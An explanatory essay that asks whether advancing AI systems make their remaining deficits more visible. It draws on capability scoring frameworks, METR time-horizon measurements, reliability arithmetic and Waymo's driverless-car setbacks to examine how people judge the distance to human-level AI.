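# How progress toward human-level AI changes the perceived distance to what is still missing

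## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do roughly everything a human can do. It is most often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though people disagree about exactly where the line falls. As AI systems have grown more capable, some of the people who watch them have reported that the goal looks further away than it did when the systems were worse, because with each advance they notice something the systems still lack. A deficit is something of this kind that a competent human can do but current AI systems cannot do reliably, or at all. The perceived distance is how much progress a person thinks remains before human-level AI, and it may differ a good deal from the actual distance.

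Steve Newman, a programmer who writes about AI, gave an example of the effect in August 2025. In the 1980s and 1990s he attended SIGGRAPH, an annual computer-graphics conference with a two-hour film show of the latest techniques. Each year's films added something the previous year's had lacked, such as shadows, diffuse lighting or light on textured surfaces. He would marvel at how real an adventurer looked in flickering torchlight. A year later, after seeing a new algorithm for the way hair moves, he would laugh at how cartoonish the same adventurer's hair had been. Newman thinks AI is a little like this, in that each new model impresses people so much that they can't see what it lacks until a better one comes along.

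The standard in this example was real hair, which looked the same from one conference to the next. The films came closer to it every year, and Newman's perception of them changed. He noticed the bad hair only after somebody had fixed it. The example therefore gives a reason to suspect that this year's film also has a flaw that nobody in the audience can see, but it doesn't yet show a growing list of unsolved problems.

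Newman had made a stronger claim two years earlier, in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023). He argued that the full extent of some problems becomes clear only gradually, as people solve parts of them (self-driving cars are his main example). Progress then has "the paradoxical effect of increasing our estimate of the problem". As AI systems master image recognition, essay writing and the bar exam, people come to see that "human-level" covers more than they had thought, and the goal seems to recede almost as fast as the field approaches it. In this version of the claim, the newly visible deficits are ones that current systems still have and that earlier systems were too weak to encounter.

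The word "almost" means the field could still be gaining ground, and Newman did not say otherwise. He concluded that estimates of when human-level AI will arrive are always likely to be too optimistic if they extrapolate from what current systems can do. His own estimate at the time was decades. He also cautioned that a particular task often turns out not to need general intelligence, so AI may master any given task sooner than expected.

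### Four things that can move separately

Newman's argument moves within a few lines from what people understand about the task, to how far away human-level AI seems, to when it will arrive. Each of these can change without the others, and none of them is the same as the state of the systems themselves. There are therefore four things to distinguish: the deficits the systems have, whether or not anyone has come across them; the deficits people notice; the distance people infer from those and from whatever else they know; and the date they forecast, which depends on that distance and on how fast they think the field is covering it.

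People can notice more deficits in an AI system even as the actual number falls. Suppose that a bookkeeper's job consists of 100 duties of about equal difficulty, and that after a year of development an AI system can do 20 of them, which leaves 80 deficits. The owner of the firm uses the system only to read receipts, so she knows of only five things it can't do. A year later the system can do 60 duties, and the number of deficits has halved to 40. But the owner now gives it a whole month's accounts, which include disputed invoices, a supplier that has changed its name, and a tax rule with an exception, and her list of its failings grows to 25.

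If she assumes her list covers everything that is missing, the remaining distance seems to have grown fivefold, from five duties to 25, when it has actually halved. Her estimate of the remaining wait also grows. At the end of the first year, the system has learned 20 duties in twelve months, so she expects it to need three more months for the last five. At the end of the second year, the pace has doubled to 40 duties a year, but with 25 left on her list, she expects to wait seven and a half months.

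She is nonetheless better informed than she was, because her first list missed 75 of the 80 deficits and her second misses 15 of 40. She is still too hopeful, since the 40 real deficits would take another full year at the second year's pace. Her partner never looks at the list and sees only that the system went from 20 duties to 60, so he might conclude that the end is much nearer than before. He would be right, although she would also be right that more is left to do than she had thought.

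The example is simple because the total number of duties, 100, is known. Nobody has such a list for human-level AI, so people have to estimate the existing deficits largely from the ones they have noticed. This makes the claim hard to test. The list of noticed deficits could grow because the systems are stuck and testers are working harder, or because the systems are improving fast and people are giving them harder work.

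A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, usually given as the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people use the word for forecasts of different things. One person may mean AI that can fully automate AI research, while another may mean AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer, and the two might arrive at different times.

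An example from November 2026 shows how a forecast date can move closer while the list of deficits stays the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, now seemed likely to come in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and several others with similar views, and traces their alarm chiefly to a study from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the AI models themselves. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the figure. Because the figure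 measures the speed of development, a forecaster who believes it can predict an earlier date without concluding that any deficit has been fixed.

In the same month, the writer Ramez Naam looked at how companies use AI on their own work and concluded that the remaining distance is longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than the well-known benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems.) Naam doesn't deny that the systems are impressive, but he disputes using scores on tidy tasks to judge the distance left in untidy ones.

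### What the strongest systems of late 2026 do well and badly

That step is risky because AI systems are above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, an uneven profile that researchers often call jaggedness. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described systems that wrote code and answered expert-level science questions, yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. A person with the first two abilities would usually have the others too, so observers who see an AI system's strengths tend to assume it has the rest.

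The newest tests show the same pattern at a higher level. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week. These are mostly tasks whose answers a computer can check.

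The models did much worse where the work called for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both findings are second-hand, and the first relies on the opinion of METR's own staff about one narrow kind of judgment. But AI would have to do this kind of work well to take over AI research.

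A second result comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) that tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and four close variants of the same task. Nearly three quarters of the remaining wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

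Those numbers don't give the failure rate on elementary tasks in general, because of how the team chose the questions. They started from AI blunders that people had shared on social media, and kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to look absurd for a system otherwise so capable. The benchmark is therefore a collection of deficits that people had noticed or would quickly notice. It does establish that the best systems still make simple errors, though rarely enough that a single try usually won't reveal them.

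Work in an ordinary job is harder to score, and AI models appear less capable there. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Deficits can also come back. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what its user wants, a problem Mowshowitz thought the field had already solved. His judgment rests on his own use and other users' reactions, but it usefully qualifies the bookkeeping example, in which the system never lost a duty it had learned.

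Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who knows AI systems well, has found their deficits getting harder to pin down. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes his experience with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch. He called the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI for his purposes as an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and most whole jobs. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and it produced six working games on the first try, although he could find no public instructions for doing this. He also asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model could fix each fault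 in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out, and he could not always tell whether the trouble was the model's taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

Mollick concludes that the unevenness is no longer about simple errors and has become harder to describe. Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that he overstates the first point. Newman holds a view similar to the second. He wrote in 2025 that current systems plainly weren't AGI, but that he couldn't say why. He considered explanations such as a lack of memory, judgment or insight, but found them all debatable and thought that what was missing was getting harder to put into words.

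This is awkward for the simplest form of the claim, that deficits become easier to see as systems improve. A deficit may be visible because people can see a system fail or, in a stronger sense, because they can say what it would need to succeed. Auden's bell-ringing game was an obvious failure, but it was hard to say what had caused it. Progress might well increase the number of failures people see while leaving them less sure what is missing.

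The first question is whether deficits do become more visible as systems improve, and in which of those senses. The second is whether experts who notice more deficits move their forecasts later, and whether the public comes to think of human-level AI as further off. The third is whether visible deficits are evidence that human-level AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, meaning a new idea that more computing power, data and engineering on existing methods would not supply. To answer the third question, the bookkeeper's employer would have had to know whether the 25 failings on her list were of the same kind as the 40 that the system had got past in the previous year, because the number of failings alone was not enough to tell.

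## How the remaining distance can be measured

Without a complete list like the 100 duties in the bookkeeping example, researchers have to measure the remaining distance to human-level AI in other ways. They can score a system on a set of human abilities, or measure how often it makes mistakes or how long a task it can complete. The same system can look close to human level on one measure and far from it on another. Even the same scores give very different distances, depending on how people combine them.

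### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by grouping mental tests on which people's scores rise and fall together.

The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and each divides into narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4% for induction, 2% for deduction, 2% for theory of mind (working out what another person knows or believes), and 1% each for planning and for adapting to a rule that nobody has stated. A grader tries the system on tasks for each skill and adds up the points. A total of 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

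| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

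On this measure, the remaining distance shrank from 73% to 43%. A third of the gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 didn't have. The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero because neither model could retain what it had learned from recent experience. The tasks for this ability include recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day and laying out a balance sheet in a format the user had explained that week.

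The totals depend a good deal on judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed test, so two graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that other weights would be reasonable. They leave out physical skills, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do everything a human can.

The 57% also describes the distance in 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the current distance. Nobody appears to have published scores for the models of 2026. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues set up for the project still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their published scores.

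### Combining the scores

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and 0% on the last. Its average score is 90%, but its lowest score is 0%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is also 0%. Whether the system appears to be nine tenths of the way to human level or nowhere near it therefore depends on which measure is used.

Whether the average or the minimum is the right measure depends on how tasks use the abilities. If each task needs only one ability, and the tasks divide evenly among the ten, the average is right, because the system can do 90% of the tasks and an employer can give the rest to a person. If every task needs all ten abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, the minimum is right, because the system can't do any of the tasks.

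The geometric mean suits work that passes through a series of stages, each needing a different ability. If each score is the chance of getting through one stage, the chance of finishing the job is the product of the scores. The geometric mean is the success rate that would give the same product if every stage had it. With nine scores of 100% and one of 50%, for instance, the job succeeds half the time. The average is 95%, the geometric mean is 93%, and the minimum is 50%.

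Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used one formula for all of these. For *n* scores, from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives low scores more influence, so the result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati applied the formula to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 got 58% on the ordinary average (one point above the total they reported), 16% on the geometric mean, and 0% at *p* = −1. He recommends averaging the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

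GPT-5's profile contains a zero, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati got 16% by replacing zeros with one millionth. Had he used 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. A figure that depends this much on an arbitrary constant isn't a good guide to the remaining distance. In support of his 24%, he notes that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

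In a more useful exercise in the same paper, he imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% on long-term memory storage and was otherwise no better. Its average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. Judged by the average, the improvement would be barely noticeable, but someone who regarded memory as the bottleneck would think the field had covered much of the remaining distance.

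Whether memory is a bottleneck depends on how well a system's other strengths can make up for weak memory. Hendrycks and colleagues see their 90% case as a warning, and say that a system with a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. But they also describe a common workaround, which is to give the model a very large amount of text at once, such as all of a program's code, so that it doesn't need to remember it. They think this is expensive and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

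GPT-6 Astra's reported success at week-long tasks suggests that such workarounds now achieve more than they did in 2025, at least when a computer can check the answer. This is only weak evidence about memory, because a task that takes a person a week may not require much learning along the way. Still, the minimum overstates the remaining distance if workarounds help at all, and the average understates it unless they work as well as the real ability.

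### What the last few percent are worth

Scores near the top of a scale can also mislead by making progress seem to have almost stopped. Suppose an AI system gets each step of a job right 90% of the time, a later version 99%, and the next 99.9%. Each new version makes a tenth as many mistakes as the one before it, but the score rises by nine points and then by less than one.

| Success on each step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success on a chain of 20 steps | Longest chain with about even odds |
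|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 10 | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 98% | 693 steps |

The third column gives the chance of finishing a 20-step job, which is the single-step success rate raised to the 20th power. A system that gets 90% of steps right fails most 20-step jobs, while one that gets 99% right finishes most of them. The final column shows no slowdown, since the longest job the system has an even chance of finishing grows about tenfold each time. An observer who looks only at single-step scores will therefore underestimate the later progress. Someone who sees a system get nine out of ten steps right may also make the opposite mistake and think it is nearly ready to do the job.

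These figures apply if each step fails independently and one mistake makes the whole job fail. Real systems can sometimes detect and correct errors, which makes long jobs easier than the table indicates.

High success rates are also hard to measure. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% success rate would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, even a flawless system would score 98% and appear to fall short of the 99% standard. Many jobs need such reliability, so a benchmark can stop being informative just before a system becomes useful for them.

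### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is a length of time rather than a percentage. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since extended it with more tasks and newer models.

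The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them automatically. METR hires skilled people to do most of them and uses their typical time on successful attempts as the length of the task. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is found in the same way.

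On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading the horizon as the time an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually complete tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon measures how hard a task is. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons. In December 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. In May 2026, it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and a reported 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A user could thus give Opus 4.5 more than half a working day's work if failure half the time were acceptable, but only jobs of less than half an hour if the limit were one failure in five.

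The choice of success rate also changes how fast the systems seem to be improving. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew almost sevenfold, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of at least 3.3. This comparison is rough, because METR used an older set of tasks for Opus 4.5, and the 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is a lower limit.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

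*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that the gap arises because an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This works like the 20-step chain, with minutes in place of steps. A system that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through the first hour and then the second.

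If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate *q* is

$$T_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

This makes the 80% horizon 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 0.0145 of it. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon would be 5 hours 9 minutes and the 99% horizon 14 minutes. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is about 60% of the predicted value, and the shortfall is larger if its true 50% horizon is more than 16 hours. The shortfall is proportionally larger for Opus 4.5, which has a predicted 80% horizon of 93 minutes, while METR measured 27.

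In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The curve's parameter *k* is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls, and it was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6. With *k* = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon lies between this figure and the constant-rate prediction.

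At 99% reliability the two predictions are much further apart, at 14 minutes for the constant rate and 50 seconds for the falling rate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the flexible one, and Ord notes that METR's implies a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody really knows how long 99% horizons are, though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

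Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a falling failure rate on METR's curve need not mean that an AI system makes fewer mistakes as it gets further into a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that a system has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour easy task or a one-hour hard task. If its failure rate never changes within a task, it will complete 73% of one-hour tasks. At one constant rate for all tasks, it would then complete only 8% of eight-hour tasks. It actually completes 36% of them, nearly all easy ones, so its failure rate appears to fall.

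Zhao looked instead at how often repeated attempts at the same task gave the same result. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models suggested that the failure rate, if anything, rises during a task. But this finding depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. Zhao thinks settling the question would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

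METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More careful work might fix the mixed results, but the tasks that the agent always fails may need an ability it doesn't have. A short horizon alone doesn't show how much of the remaining distance comes from each problem.

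### How far the time horizon can be trusted

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, which include too few long ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems scored so high that their results barely distinguished them. Small choices in the analysis matter more when a task set is nearly saturated. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

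METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, responded to this problem. According to Newsroom America, it includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended work, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The new tasks extend the scale, but a task's length is less certain if nobody has timed a person doing it.

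Errors in the human times can change the horizons a lot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would lengthen them by 28% to 47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so its growth rate is more certain than its length, although the doubling time would also be wrong if METR had given harder tasks to stronger people.

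Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to work out how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Between about two and 30 minutes, it hardly rises. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An observer who saw the first jump might well have expected the second to be just as easy.

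The scale also has no point marked "human level". METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and come from a few technical fields. The human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a computer can't score.

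People don't succeed at every task in METR's set either. By Ord's reading of the original data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. By that comparison, Mythos Preview had gone well past the people used as the standard. Yet even newer models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Naam describes a widening gap between benchmark trends and real research, and this gap appears at 80% success in OpenAI's internal data for June to October 2026.

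### The missing list of what people do

Newman, in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, argues that the tests measure only what is easy to measure, though he doesn't think they are wrong. He complains that some people predict that AI will be able to do everything a person can do by the following year, even though nobody in the field has "bothered to characterize what people actually do". He thinks this omission undermines all forecasts of AI progress. That is too strong for a narrow forecast, such as when AI will be able to complete a certain kind of programming task, but the omission is a serious problem for any estimate of the distance to human-level AI.

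Hendrycks and colleagues say that their list of ten abilities isn't exhaustive, and that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. The list covers what a mind can do rather than the work people do with it. A bookkeeper needs arithmetic and memory, but she also needs to know which suppliers will wait for their money and when to ask the owner about an odd payment, and nobody may have written this down.

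Any percentage therefore depends on which tasks somebody happened to include. If the owner knows of 60 duties and the system can do 54 of them, she will say that it is 90% finished. If she then discovers 40 more that the system cannot do, the figure drops to 54%, although the system has not changed.

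## How solving one problem brings the next into view

The owner in that example could have overlooked 40 duties without being careless or biased. Some problems stay hidden until somebody has solved others, so even a very careful observer would tend to find more deficits as a system improved. A machine can also have one ability without another that goes with it in people, so a success may reveal less about a machine than it would about a person. And when AI speeds up most of a job, the tasks it can't speed up come to take up most of the working day.

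### Obstacles that appear in sequence

In 2007, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, in which driverless cars had to get through mock city traffic. The promising results set off a multibillion-dollar race to put such cars on public roads. Sixteen years later, as Newman wrote in Second Thoughts, the cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but still weren't ready for general use.

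Newman explained the delay by the order in which problems turn up. A car has to stay in its lane before it can go out on the roads, where its makers can learn how it copes with windblown rubbish. It has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet fire crews. By 2023 the cars had improved enough to be out driving into fire scenes by mistake, and one run by Cruise, then a leading robotaxi company, had driven into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. People had also started confusing the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and Newman knew of nobody who had predicted this.

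He thinks cancer research has gone the same way. Researchers needed drugs that could attack cancer cells at all before they could discover that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another. That discovery led them to see cancer as many diseases that share uncontrolled cell growth.

Part of the delay in finding such problems comes from the arithmetic of rare events. If a situation comes up at random, on average once every *m* miles, the chance that a fleet of cars has met it at least once after *d* miles is

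$$1 - e^{-d/m}$$

If a situation comes up on average once in a million miles, self-driving cars have a 1% chance of encountering it in 10,000 miles, a 63% chance in a million, and a nearly 100% chance in ten million. Engineers might think of the situation in advance, but they can't count on seeing it until their cars are good enough to drive that far.

Newman overstates the case when he calls this learning process "necessarily sequential". His own list of hazards includes detours, roadworks and police directing traffic, and he accepts that most people had some idea of these from the beginning. He thinks they couldn't grasp how many such cases there would be. Roadworks were a different sort of surprise from the traffic cones, because people already knew that roadworks existed but could learn only by driving how badly a particular car would handle them.

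In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compared language models with self-driving cars. He said his Tesla looked as if it could do everything but clearly had a long way to go in reliability, and that language models might be in a similar position. He didn't expect the models to have little economic value, but if they did, he thought it would be because people still had to check all their answers.

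Sutskever was talking about reliability, and a car can be unreliable at something its makers have known about for years. But his point and Newman's are hard to separate in practice, because once a system handles ordinary cases well, most of its failures come from unusual ones, and some of these will be new to everybody.

### Driverless cars since 2023

Newman's account is now out of date. Cruise lost its California deployment permit and its permit to test cars without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly paper. Waymo, the other company he discussed, grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from a few markets to 15, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. The obstacles of 2023 evidently didn't prevent Waymo from building a large driverless service.

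As Waymo's service grew, it met new obstacles. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began driving on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and started again in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 where people were working. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else.

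CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also reports that cars drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Most of these hazards were foreseeable in 2007. Roadworks were a known hazard too, but freeway service showed that Waymo's software couldn't yet deal with closed freeway lanes reliably, and that the repairs made after May weren't enough.

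One failure fits the idea that solving one problem reveals the next. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car could fail this way only because it could already follow hand signals.

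News about crashes can give the impression that self-driving cars are getting worse, because total crashes can rise as a fleet grows even while crashes per mile fall. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), but the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data, described in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), also found a falling rate.

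### How much a growing list should change an estimate

Suppose a team has a list of *n* known problems, and each problem it solves reveals *r* new ones on average. Solving the first *n* brings up *nr* more, solving those brings up *nr*², and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the expected total is

$$n + nr + nr^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

With ten known problems and *r* = 0.9, the total is 100. Once the team has solved the first ten, its list has nine new ones. The team seems to have made almost no progress, although it has done a tenth of the work. This is close to Newman's picture of a receding goal. If *r* were 1 or more, the list would never get shorter on average.

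A forecaster who knew *r* would have expected about 100 problems from the start, so the nine new ones wouldn't change her estimate of the distance. Her list of known problems could grow for years, and her estimate would rise only if more turned up than she had expected. Newman's warning about over-optimistic forecasts therefore applies to people who treat the known list as complete. Someone who has learned from 20 years of work on driverless cars could overcorrect and become too pessimistic.

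The formula treats all problems as equally hard and *r* as constant, and both assumptions are probably wrong. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for human-level AI. But a team can at least count the problems its last few solutions revealed, which is better than assuming that solutions reveal none.

### Why success at chess or an exam can mislead

In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess. The only chess players they knew of were humans, who could also do many other things. Programmers then built decent chess programs that worked largely by searching through possible moves and could do almost nothing else.

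Newman thinks something similar happened in 2023 with AP Biology, an American exam that covers first-year university material. Five years earlier, almost anyone would have said that a top mark required substantial reasoning. After GPT-4 did well, he concluded in Second Thoughts that shallow reasoning was enough when combined with an enormous store of knowledge.

Chess and the exam were both proxies, tasks that people take as a sign of a wider ability because humans who do well at them usually have it. An exam works as a proxy when candidates have no good way to pass without that ability. Students can't memorise the whole literature of biology, so most who pass a biology exam must be able to reason about the subject. If a candidate can get the same mark another way, the mark is much weaker evidence of the wider ability.

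Passing an exam can be much weaker evidence of good reasoning for a machine than for a student, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a student reasons well about biology. Students who reason well pass 90% of the time, and those who reason badly pass 5% of the time. If the student passes, the chance that she reasons well rises to 95%. Now suppose the candidate is a machine that has read most of the world's biology textbooks. It would pass 90% of the time if it reasoned well, and 80% of the time even if it reasoned badly. Starting from the same 50%, a pass raises the chance that the machine reasons well to only 53%.

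The pass doesn't count against the machine either, since a good mark is compatible with good reasoning, and Newman's verdict on GPT-4 was an interpretation. But an examiner who applied the human pass rates to the machine would be almost sure that it could reason. Later failures would force her to raise her estimate of the remaining distance to human level, even though the distance itself hadn't changed.

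Several AI successes can make human-level AI seem closer than it is if they all depend on the same strength, because they give little reason to expect success at tasks that require other strengths. Newman discussed a *Time* magazine chart showing AI reaching human level at one task after another, including handwriting recognition, reading comprehension and code generation. He noted that a new employee could do any of these in her first five minutes on the job, and that each consisted of pieces that took a few minutes and needed no second attempt.

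Half of that description is out of date, because the best systems now complete some tasks that take people many hours and usually require revision and second attempts. The point about new employees has held up better, since METR's tasks are still mostly self-contained and even the newest models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Moravec's paradox

People have tended to misjudge proxies in the same direction. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has refined sight and movement for perhaps a billion years but abstract thought for less than 100,000. On this account, people find abstract thought hard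 because they are not yet very good at it, while they see and move so well that they don't notice doing it.

The explanation predicts which abilities people will leave out when they list what a mind does. They will think of chess and algebra before they think of telling a cup from a chair. In 1965, when programs could already prove theorems in logic, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Many researchers of the time expected vision and common sense to follow soon after logic, and learned how hard these were only when they tried to build them.

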